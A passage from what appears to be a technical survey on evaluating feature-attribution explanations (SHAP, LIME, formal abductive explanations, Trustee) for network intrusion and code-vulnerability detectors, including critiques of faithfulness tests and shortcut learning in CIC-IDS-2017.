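Independent replacement identifies the right feature for each detector, but only by querying impossible flows, with a standard deviation of 200 and a variance of 100. The last row assumes a repair routine that recalculates the variance from the standard deviation. With this repair, the explainer queries only possible flows, but it gives all the credit to the standard deviation, even for the detector that never uses it. The invariance theorem makes an error of this kind unavoidable for any black-box explainer confined to possible flows. The two detectors return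 the same scores for all such flows, so the explainer must give both the same explanation, and no single explanation can credit only the feature in use for both. Which feature a detector uses matters in practice if a fault in the flow-recording software corrupts the variance column, because only the variance detector would fail.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an abstract version of this example, with a function that takes two identical features but uses only one. They regard independent replacement as correct in principle. They argue that a classifier's inputs cause its output, so measuring the effect of one input means setting that input by hand, which breaks its usual connection to the others. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used independent replacement as an approximation, which Janzing and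 colleagues consider better than the definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They also describe a problem with estimating these values directly from training records. If every value in a record is unique, as can easily happen with durations measured in microseconds, no other record matches it on any feature. The first feature in the order then accounts for the entire change in the score, so averaging over all orders gives every feature equal credit. Accepting approximate matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

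In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional values using a test on outlier detection. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features that normally rise and fall together. In 1% of the records, the first five features went against the rest. A detector found these outliers with 100% accuracy, and they counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest Shapley values. Independent replacement was wrong in a quarter of cases with the least noise and two-thirds with the most, while the conditional method made far fewer errors. Independent replacement did worse because it combines values from different records, which breaks the normal pattern and creates new outliers. Explanations of a network anomaly detector that relies on similar patterns could have the same problem.

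Frye and colleagues also showed that independent replacement can hide what a classifier depends on. They modified a network that predicts income so that independent replacement gave no credit to a person's sex, while keeping the network's predictions the same for 98.5% of the data. The conditional values changed little. A vendor could use the same technique to hide a detector's reliance on a shortcut.

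Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they changed loan applicants' features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. Independent replacement did much better, but the test favours it by construction. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta_i$ and average $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value of feature $i$ is

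$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

This is exactly how much the output falls when the feature changes to its average. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' faithfulness test also replaces features with averages, which may partly explain why SHAP ranked first.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40, because a model may use only one gene from a correlated group and miss the one that matters. Sarpong and Commey also base the choice on the purpose, but they report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent replacement for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland reject it for risk management.

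Attempts at a compromise have their own problems. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes multiplying each score by how common the record is. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this explains the product instead of the classifier, and they construct a case in which the only feature a model uses gets no credit. Their method, ManifoldShap, replaces features independently but discards combinations outside a chosen region of realistic records. They report that it is much less sensitive to correlations than conditional values. But if two features are as closely tied as the standard deviation and variance, it would discard every mismatched pair and split the credit evenly, as the conditional method does.

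Conditional values also require a model of how the features depend on one another, so errors in that model can affect the explanation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two current software packages provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for these values, and develops such intervals for importance across a whole dataset. Feature rankings based on conditional values can also change when a team retrains its detector. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if two correlated features have equal effects and interchangeable roles, then for any model in which one ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does.

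How realistic the records should be also depends on the question. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accepts impossible cases, such as teenage grandmothers, when the aim is only to reproduce a model's decision boundary. A security team often wants to know how its detector would respond to a new attack. An attacker can't send a UDP flow with a SYN flag, but can send a possible flow unlike any in the training data. Restricting the explainer to flows that obey protocol rules would exclude only the impossible flow, while restricting it to familiar traffic would exclude both.

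## Checking explanations against each other and against known answers

The result of a removal test depends on how the evaluator replaces a feature, and neither protocol rules nor realistic data determine which replacement to use. Two other kinds of check don't require choosing a replacement. Researchers can run several explainers on the same decision and see whether they agree, or compare an explanation with an answer from another source, such as a logical proof or the line of code that contains a bug.

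### How far explainers agree

Top-k overlap ignores the order of the features. Spearman correlation takes order into account by comparing two complete rankings of $n$ features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. The result is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tied features each take the average of the ranks they occupy, and the ordinary correlation between the ranks then replaces the formula. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers the result as much as a swap at the top, although an analyst reads only the top. Rank-biased overlap corrects for this:

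$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} A_k$$

$A_k$ is the top-k overlap, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. The lower $p$ is, the more the result depends on the first few features.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most considered explanations to be in conflict if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none compared the attribution values, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of a probability are not in the same units. Krishna and colleagues then tested six explainers on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. In a survey of 24 data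 scientists, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary rule for resolving conflicts, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them.

Intrusion detectors have the same problem. Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Agree to Disagree*, compared six explainers on five types of classifier and three traffic datasets. They give the following top fives for a neural network's decision on one randomly chosen flow:

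| Explainer | Five most influential features, in order |
|---|---|
| SHAP | FIN flag, SYN flag, type of service, PSH flag, UDP |
| LIME | Type of service, UDP, RST flag, FIN flag, PSH flag |
| Saliency (the gradient at the record itself) | Duration, type of service, packets, RST flag, UDP |
| Integrated Gradients | FIN flag, SYN flag, packets, TCP, ACK flag |
| DeepLIFT | FIN flag, SYN flag, packets, ACK flag, TCP |

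Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave the same top five features, while LIME and Integrated Gradients shared only the FIN flag. The network used ten features, so two random sets of five would share 2.5 on average. Dietz and colleagues include this chance level as a baseline, which earlier comparisons of top-ranked features often lacked. Without it, readers might mistake an overlap of one half for moderate agreement.

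Flow records contain many near-duplicate features, so two explainers may disagree only because they assign importance to different copies of the same information. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *I Choose You*, tested whether removing near-duplicates before training makes SHAP and LIME agree more. They used six methods to select ten features, then measured how many features appeared in both explainers' top five with the same sign. They also used a stricter measure that counts matches from the top of the list and stops at the first mismatch.

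Dietz and colleagues began with artificial data, in which five features determined the class and up to 50 more were informative, redundant, exact copies or noise. When the extra features were copies, the best method grouped correlated features and kept one from each group. When they were noise, the same method did worse than the others, because a column of noise correlates with nothing and so forms its own group. Selecting features at random gave the highest agreement on the stricter measure when the extra features were informative, but the classifier's accuracy was poor. Dietz and colleagues suspect that random selection often left one strong feature among weak ones, which made the top feature easy to agree on.

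Results on real intrusion datasets were mixed. On the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS-2017, most selection methods raised agreement slightly for a neural network, but the method with the largest gain also lowered the classifier's performance by roughly 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, agreement was already high, and selection sometimes reduced it.

The gains on CIC-IDS-2017 look even smaller when compared with chance agreement. Selection cut the number of features from about 70 to 10, which raises the expected overlap between two random sets of five features from 0.07 to 0.5. Requiring signs to match lowers both figures, and real explainers would rarely choose a useless feature from the 70. Even so, agreement should have risen just because there were fewer features to choose from, so a marginal rise is weak evidence that removing duplicates helped.

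### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

Two explainers can agree because they share an assumption. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the record with a baseline input, so an unsuitable baseline can distort both explanations in the same way. LIME and KernelSHAP can both run the classifier on impossible inputs, such as a UDP flow with a SYN flag, and an erratic score for such an input would distort both explanations. A team that chooses the top features by a vote across five explainers may therefore be treating methods that share an assumption as independent evidence.

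Agreement between explainers can also come from how the classifier was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explainers as something a developer can control during training. A developer who trains for agreement will tend to get it, but this doesn't show that either explainer describes the resulting model correctly. Agreement can also come from how the queries were prepared. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' repair routine made the explanations of two detectors match, but the attributions still depended on the repair rule.

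Disagreement between explainers is equally hard to interpret. If a detector uses the radius of a circle and a second column holds the diameter, one explainer may credit only the radius while another splits the credit between the two columns. Both could be right about what they are designed to measure. Disagreement does show that the explanation for that decision depends on the choice of explainer, which is a good reason to look for separate evidence.

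### Formal explanations

A formal explanation comes from a proof about the classifier instead of a sample of its scores. The most common kind, an abductive explanation, is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it for a classifier $\kappa$ that assigns a class to every record. A set of features $M$ is sufficient for the decision on record $x$ if

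$$\text{for every record } z:\quad \bigl(z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in M\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(z) = \kappa(x)$$

The set is minimal if letting any one of its features vary makes it insufficient. "Smallest" therefore means that every feature in the set is needed, and one decision may have several minimal sets of different sizes.

Suppose a detector raises an alert if a connection shows sign A and at least one of signs B and C. A connection shows all three. A and B together guarantee the alert whatever C is, so {A, B} is a minimal reason, and so is {A, C}. The set {B, C} does not guarantee the alert, because there is no alert without A.

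The Shapley calculation scores an alert as 1 and no alert as 0, and treats an absent sign as not shown. The three signs can be added in six orders, and a sign's Shapley value is the fraction of those orders in which adding it triggers the alert. B triggers it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, B or C is already present when A is added, so A triggers it. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/6 for C.

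Removing B alone changes nothing, because C is enough to keep the alert in place.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sign belong to some minimal reason? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it belong to every minimal reason? | Yes | No | No |
| Does removing it alone stop the alert? | Yes | No | No |
| What is its average effect over all orders? | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

B matters, doesn't matter or matters a little, depending on what we ask about the detector, and each answer is correct. Two explainers can therefore disagree without either being wrong, as when one gives B a score of zero and the other gives it 1/6.

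Formal methods can also find the minimal sets of features whose change could reverse the decision. Here these sets are {A} and {B, C}, so an attacker who wants to avoid the alert must hide either A or both B and C. These sets and the minimal reasons determine each other. Every minimal reason contains at least one feature from each of these sets, and vice versa.

A formal explanation's guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including those no network could produce. The two detectors described earlier give every possible flow the same score but differ on an impossible one, a UDP flow with a SYN flag. Suppose both raise an alert when the score exceeds 0.5, and both flag a UDP flow without a SYN flag. For Detector 1, the minimal reason for the alert is the protocol alone. For Detector 2, it is the protocol and the missing SYN flag together, since a SYN flag would cancel the alert.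 Formal explanations are exact, but a detector's scores on impossible traffic can change them, as they change LIME and SHAP explanations. Restricting the proof to records that obey the protocol rules would give both detectors the same explanation.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal reason and irrelevant if it belongs to none. They argue that Shapley values can mislead because the values sometimes give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one. Earlier criticism mostly concerned errors in tools that estimate Shapley values. This objection also applies to the exact values, so more sampling would not fix the problem.

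This can happen with a small detector that raises an alert only if a connection shows at least one of three signs and comes from an untrusted address. Suppose a connection from an untrusted address shows none of the signs. Their absence guarantees that there is no alert, wherever the connection comes from, so the address is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang compute the value of a set of features by fixing those features and averaging the output over all possible values of the rest, with equal weight. Of the 16 possible records for this detector, 7 raise an alert. Fixing the address as untrusted doubles the average output from 7/16 to 7/8. The Shapley value of the address is 17/64, and that of each missing sign is −15/64. The address has the largest value, and it counts towards an alert, although the address played no part in ruling one out.

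One reply is that the two approaches measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up that defends the criticism, reports this objection and rejects it, arguing that the numbers will mislead a decision-maker whatever meaning someone assigns to them. It also quotes a claim from early work on Shapley explanations that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of zero.

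The example supports what the critics say about how people read the values, but not what they say about the mathematics. The rule behind the quoted claim requires zero only for a feature that never changes the average output, whichever other features are fixed. The address changes that output when at least one sign is unknown, so its nonzero value doesn't break the rule. An analyst who takes 17/64 to mean that the address was the main reason for this verdict would still be wrong, because the value describes how the average output changes as the detector's inputs become known. The quoted wording makes this easy to miss.

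NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), according to the paper, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted a heavily revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Formal explanations also have limits. Unlike Shapley values, they don't rank the features within a minimal reason. They can also be very demanding to compute, as Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge, but so can exact Shapley values.

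### Formal explanations of network traffic

*Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) compares SHAP and LIME with formal explanations on intrusion data. XReason is an open-source tool that explains boosted trees built with XGBoost, and the paper's extension, XReason+, also handles LightGBM. XReason+ turns each threshold in a tree, such as "more than 1,000 packets", into a yes-or-no variable, and each path from root to leaf into a logical constraint. A solver can then search for a record that shares a chosen set of values with the original but gets a different class. If none exists, those values guarantee the decision.

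They trained a LightGBM classifier on a reduced version of CIC-IDS-2017 with 18 features, after removing highly correlated ones. It scored between 90% and 93% on standard measures of accuracy. For each decision, they gave the features in the formal explanation rank 1 and all the others the next rank, then compared this ranking with those from SHAP and LIME. Besides Spearman correlation and rank-biased overlap, they used Kendall's tau, which compares the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in the opposite order.

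| Measure | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, average | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Spearman correlation, range | −0.28 to 0.59 | −0.70 to 0.72 |
| Kendall's tau, average | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Rank-biased overlap, average | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Jemaa and colleagues conclude that their method is more correct than SHAP and LIME. The low average scores show that neither explainer is a good way to find the minimal reason that XReason+ returns, but they are much weaker evidence that SHAP and LIME describe the classifier wrongly, because even an ideal explainer would get imperfect scores.

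One cause is the formal ranking, which has only two levels. If a minimal reason contains $m$ of the $n$ features and an explainer ranks exactly those features first, without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3m(n-m)}{n^2-1}}$$

With 18 features, the highest possible score is 0.87, when the reason contains nine of them. The maximum is 0.72 for a reason with four features and 0.65 for one with three, so LIME's best score of 0.72 could be a perfect match.

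A more serious problem is that a decision can have several minimal reasons. Suppose XReason+ explained the three-sign alert with {A, B}. An explainer that ranks the signs A, B, C would score 0.87, and one that ranks them A, C, B would score 0, although {A, C} is an equally good reason. The exact Shapley values would score 0.5. It would be fairer to find all the minimal reasons, then either use the one closest to each explainer's ranking or score each feature by how many of the reasons contain it.

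The rank-biased overlap is hard to interpret because Jemaa and colleagues do not report $p$. Two random orders of 18 features would average about 0.27 with $p = 0.8$ and about 0.47 with $p = 0.9$, if overlap beyond the end of the lists counts as complete. The reported averages of 0.39 and 0.37 fall between these values, so they could be better or worse than chance, depending on $p$.

Jemaa and colleagues also used the formal explanations to attack the classifier. By changing features in those explanations, they reversed 2,821 of the 8,853 decisions in their test set, including two-thirds of those that had labelled a record as an attack. This is consistent with how formal explanations work, since reversing a decision requires changing at least one feature in every minimal reason for it. But they did not run the same attack on features chosen by SHAP, LIME or chance, so the result does not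 show that formal explanations are a better way to choose which features to change.

### Why SHAP's stability scores conflict

Jemaa and colleagues ran each explainer twice on the same records. SHAP returned identical scores and rankings, whereas LIME's changed every time. In Warnecke and colleagues' malware study, however, SHAP's top features varied so much between runs that its stability on one detector was only 0.007.

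The results most likely differ because the two studies used different versions of SHAP. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP, which relies on random sampling, and some of their inputs had hundreds of thousands of features. Jemaa and colleagues do not name their version, but their classifier was an ensemble of trees, so they may well have used TreeSHAP, which gives the same result every time. KernelSHAP does too if the random seed is fixed, but a seed that applied to the whole experiment would probably have made LIME's results repeatable as well.

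Dietz and colleagues specified in both of their studies that they used TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP. Other researchers could avoid apparent conflicts by also naming their algorithms, since "SHAP is stable" may be true of one algorithm and false of another. Stability also had little to do with correctness in the XReason+ results. SHAP's explanations were identical across repeated runs and LIME's never were, but LIME's average correlation with the formal ranking was slightly higher.

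### Testing explanations against known vulnerable lines

Vulnerable code provides another kind of known answer, because a programmer can often point to the faulty line. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether explainers find such lines. They applied ten explanation methods to seven neural networks that classify pieces of C and C++ code as vulnerable or safe. The code came from a public collection of test programs and from real projects with published vulnerabilities.

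They used a removal test, which they call fidelity, and line coverage, which is the share of the known vulnerable code that the explanation included. They distinguished triggering lines, where the flaw takes effect, from fixing lines, which the repair changes. They also calculated the coverage of a random explanation and the highest coverage possible for an explanation of the same length.

For the three detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens, the results on the test programs were as follows, with seven tokens in each explanation:

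| Detector | Fall in score, LIME | Fall in score, SHAP | Fixing-line coverage, LIME | Fixing-line coverage, SHAP | Random coverage | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| SySeVR | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

LIME did better on the removal test for all three detectors, and SHAP did better at finding the fixing lines. The same was true on code from real projects. Both explainers' coverage was closer to random than to the highest possible. For detectors that represent code as a graph, the gap between the two tests could be wider. GNNExplainer lowered one detector's score by 74% to 92%, but covered only 7% to 64% of the triggering lines, depending on the length of the explanation.

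Coverage may be low because the explainer described the detector wrongly or because the detector did not use the vulnerable line. Cheng and colleagues found strong evidence that the detectors were at least partly to blame. They made small random changes to vulnerable code. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the changes that reversed the verdict touched neither the triggering nor the fixing lines. The detectors also labelled most programs as vulnerable even after the researchers had repaired them in ways absent from the training data. A faithful explanation of such a detector would often have to highlight lines other than the vulnerable ones.

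Cheng and colleagues conclude that removal tests are unsuitable for judging explainers in vulnerability detection. That follows if the purpose is to help a programmer find the bug. But if the purpose is to find out what the detector relies on, a large fall in the detector's score combined with low line coverage suggests that the detector reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Line coverage tests the detector and the explainer together, so low coverage cannot show which of them failed.

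One of their experiments comes closer to separating the two. They retrained four detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs that differed mainly in the fixing lines, so the detectors had few other differences to learn. For three of the four, they compared explanations from before and after retraining. If an explainer follows what a detector has learned, its coverage of the fixing lines should rise. With seven tokens, SHAP's coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.34 on TokenLSTM. Masking those lines also lowered the detector's score by 0.59, slightly more than the 0.53 before retraining, which supports the idea that the detector had come to rely on them. On Reveal, a graph detector, the coverage of the explainer GradCAM rose from 0.40 to 0.68, but masking the lines had slightly less effect than before retraining. GradCAM's improvement is therefore harder to attribute to a change in the detector.

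The known answers may also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite an audit that found labelling errors in 20% to 71% of the entries in real-world vulnerability datasets. Flow records rarely come with equivalent known answers, because no single column contains the attack. Researchers can instead use artificial data with known rules. Dietz and colleagues report that, in tests on artificial tables and intrusion data, methods that alter the input described neural networks better than gradient-based methods did. Warnecke and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on malware.

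### Choosing a criterion by purpose

Some of these conflicts may not be measurement errors. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the usual definition of faithfulness is incomplete. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of attributions does not specify how it should be interpreted. A reader could take it as a prediction of how the score will change, as the features the decision depends on, or as features that are enough to produce that decision, and each reading requires a different test.

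Three common tests can provably rank explanations in contradictory ways. The proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first test, infidelity, is the average squared difference between these falls and the attributions. The other two tests use only the two highest-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when those two are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those two remain.

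| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The attributions in the first row exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19 points, while their separate effects add up to only 3, and only the last explanation ranks that pair highest. Results for the three-sign alert also depend on the test. Removing B and C together stops the alert, so {B, C} scores perfectly on comprehensiveness, but B and C cannot produce the alert without A, so the set fails on sufficiency.

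Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They reconstruct eight published tests this way. Their framework covers only tests of a fixed model, not those that retrain it. They then ask what could justify each choice in a particular setting, using the example of the notices that US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, which have to state the principal reasons for the denial.

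The lender's notice should explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and help the applicant see where it fell short. Both aims favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than with an ideal customer. By the same reasoning, an explanation of an alert should compare the connection with one that narrowly avoided an alert rather than with a row of zeros.

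The purpose of an explanation does not determine how it should treat features that act together. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally, so each of the combined factors gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Ranking factors by how much risk would fall if each were corrected alone would solve this case, but it would fail where a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so both would be ranked as having no effect. B and C are in the same position in the three-sign alert.

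A security team can often specify what it needs from an explanation. An analyst confirming the three-sign alert needs a minimal reason, because checking A and B is enough to show that the alert was justified under the detector's rule. An engineer who learns that the sensor for B was faulty needs to know that removing B alone would not have stopped the alert. A team that wants to know how an attacker could avoid the alert needs the sets {A} and {B, C}. None of these tasks requires dividing credit among the signs. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 suit someone who needs shares that add up, such as a manager totaling each sign's contribution over thousands of alerts.

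## Using explanations to find what a detector wrongly learned

An engineer may use an explanation to look for faults in a detector. If the explanation suggests that the detector relies on a shortcut, the engineer can test this by changing that pattern in the traffic and seeing whether the detector fails. Warnecke and colleagues found shortcuts in malware detectors by reading explanations of individual files. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built a tool called Trustee to look for shortcuts in traffic classifiers, then checked its findings against altered or newly recorded traffic.

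Trustee explains a whole classifier by training a decision tree to imitate it. An engineer then reads the tree's rules for signs that the classifier learned the wrong thing. Jacobs and colleagues considered LIME, SHAP and LEMNA unsuitable for this job because they explain single decisions, so what they show about the classifier depends on which decisions someone selects.

### How Trustee extracts a tree

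Trustee is a black-box method. It needs a dataset, preferably the training data, and a way to get the classifier's predictions.

1. Trustee labels every record with the classifier's prediction, so that the tree learns to copy the classifier, mistakes included.
2. It draws a random sample of the records and divides it into a training part and a test part. Jacobs and colleagues suggest sampling 30%.
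3. It trains a tree on the first part and finds the records in the second part on which the tree and the classifier disagree. It adds extra copies of these to the pool, so later samples contain more of them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, typically 50 times, and keeps the tree that imitates the classifier best.
5. It prunes this tree to the $k$ branches that classify the most records.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, typically ten times, and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

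Jacobs and colleagues call the quality of the imitation fidelity, a word that Cheng and colleagues used for a removal test. If the classifier assigns classes, fidelity is the tree's F1 score with the classifier's predictions in place of the true labels. If the detector returns a number, such as an anomaly score, fidelity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \bigl(f(x)-t(x)\bigr)^2}{\sum_x \bigl(f(x)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

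where $f(x)$ is the detector's score for a record, $t(x)$ is the tree's and $\bar f$ is the detector's average score. A perfect copy has a fidelity of 1. A tree that always returns the average has a fidelity of 0, and a tree that does worse than that has a negative one.

Pruning makes the tree readable but lowers its fidelity. Jacobs and colleagues argue that branches with few records mostly reflect quirks of the training data, and that a few large branches are often enough to reveal a problem. The sixth step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without this step, most trees agreed closely with one another, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%.

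Trustee also produces a report that shows how many records follow each branch and how the values of the important features are distributed. Someone who knows the protocols and the dataset's history still has to decide whether a rule makes sense.

### The Heartbleed case

Heartbleed is a flaw in software that encrypts internet connections. A computer can send a short "heartbeat" message to check that the other side is still there, and the other side sends the message back. An attacker sends a short message but claims it is much longer, and a vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with whatever is next in its memory.

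CIC-IDS-2017 contains a few Heartbleed attacks. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the dataset's features to tell 13 types of attack and benign traffic apart, and they reproduced the excellent scores in earlier publications. Since the test portion had as few as three Heartbleed records, they then balanced the training data by oversampling the rare classes, and trained the forest again. Trustee's full tree had 899 nodes, too many to read. With $k = 3$, it shrank to the following rules:

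| Rule, in order | Class | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| The server's longest packet exceeds about 12,000 bytes | Heartbleed | 7% |
| The destination port is 21 or lower | Password guessing over FTP | 7% |
| The destination port is 22 | Password guessing over SSH | 7% |
| None of these | Remaining classes | 79% |

With 14 equally common classes, each class makes up about 7% of the records, so each of the first three rules captures roughly one whole class. The small tree has four leaves, so it can predict at most four of the 14 classes and match the forest on at most 29% of the balanced records. The fidelity of 0.99 that Jacobs and colleagues report for this case must therefore refer to a much larger tree.

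The two port rules are probably shortcuts, because ports 21 and 22 are where FTP and SSH normally run. The Heartbleed rule is more plausible, since a server that leaks its memory does send long replies, but it also seems to reflect how the attacker used the connection. When Jacobs and colleagues removed the feature behind that rule, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed records almost as well. The original packet recordings showed that the attacker had never closed the connection between heartbeat messages, which produced unusually high values for both features.

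A real attacker could easily close the connection. Jacobs and colleagues used the same attack tool to generate 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks, closing each connection as soon as the server leaked data. The forest missed all of them, and its F1 score for Heartbleed fell from 1.0 to 0.

This shows that the forest had not learned to recognise Heartbleed in general. It also suggests that the small tree, which led the researchers to this fault, described it incorrectly. The new attacks had much shorter total times but a similar maximum packet length. If their longest packets also exceeded 12,000 bytes, the tree's first rule would have caught them. The forest missed them, so it must have relied on the timing or something else the rule leaves out.

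Jacobs and colleagues also do not report a control set of new attacks that kept the connection open, so other differences between the two recordings may have contributed to the failure. The perfect score before the change is weak evidence too if it comes from only three test records.

### Faults in the datasets

Many shortcuts come from how researchers recorded or processed the traffic. nPrintML, another system that Jacobs and colleagues examined, uses the first five packets of a connection and gives each bit of their headers its own column, for a total of 4,480. A column contains −1 if the packet lacks that bit. The system reached an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, and Trustee imitated it with a fidelity of 0.999.

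The first rule in the tree checks one bit of the time-to-live field, a counter that every router lowers by one. In the test network, the attackers were outside and the ordinary users were inside. Computers commonly start the counter at 64 or 128. In eight-digit binary, both numbers have a 0 in the third place, but after one router they become 63 and 127, which have a 1 there. That bit can therefore show whether a packet came from outside. The operating systems were a second clue, because most attacks came from a Linux machine that started at 64 and the denial-of-service floods came from a Windows machine that started at 128.

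Data processing created another shortcut. In the version of the data that nPrint's developers published, most port scans consist of one packet, the scanner's request to open a connection, unlike in the original recordings. The columns for the second packet are therefore all −1 in these scans, and the system can use those values to identify a port scan.

Jacobs and colleagues tested nPrintML on about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, where most port scans included a second packet that the scanner sent to cancel its request.

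| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

Precision is the share of the system's predictions for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class that it finds. The missing packet explains the port scan result well. The other figures are harder to interpret because the campus network differs from the test network in many ways. The labels also came from Suricata, another intrusion detector, so any mistakes it made count against nPrintML.

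Errors can also arise when a program groups packets into flow records. A TCP connection normally ends when each side sends a packet with a FIN flag and the other side acknowledges it. If the program closes the record at the first FIN, the last few packets form a second record that contains no data. Researchers who label records by address and time will then label the leftover record from an attack as an attack and an almost identical one from ordinary browsing as normal. A classifier can't separate the two by their behaviour, so it can only get both right by using something incidental, such as the port.

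*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) is a case study of CIC-IDS-2017. It describes the lack of training data that represent modern traffic as one of the field's hardest problems. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examines errors in CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. *Pillars of Sand* (Engelen, Flood and colleagues, 2022) examines the state of intrusion datasets in general.

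### Trustee and SHAP on four neural detectors

*Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) applies Trustee and KernelSHAP to four detectors that use autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. If an autoencoder has trained on normal traffic, a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. Kitsune uses a group of autoencoders, and ENIDrift uses a group that it updates as traffic changes. HorusEye has a single modified autoencoder, and HELAD combines an autoencoder with a recurrent network. Fu (2026) applies the same two explanation tools to a detector for cars' internal networks.

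Kumar and Thing also tried LIME and LEMNA, but neither worked with these detectors. In theory, LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but its software requires a probability for each class, which the detectors do not return. The available LEMNA software supports only basic types of network.

They used CIC-IDS-2017 and a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. The recording covers a network with nine such devices and about 760,000 packets, of which the first 120,000 are benign. Trustee achieved the following fidelity:

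| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned ($k = 10$) | CIC-IDS-2017, full tree | CIC-IDS-2017, pruned ($k = 10$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0.929 | 0.53 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
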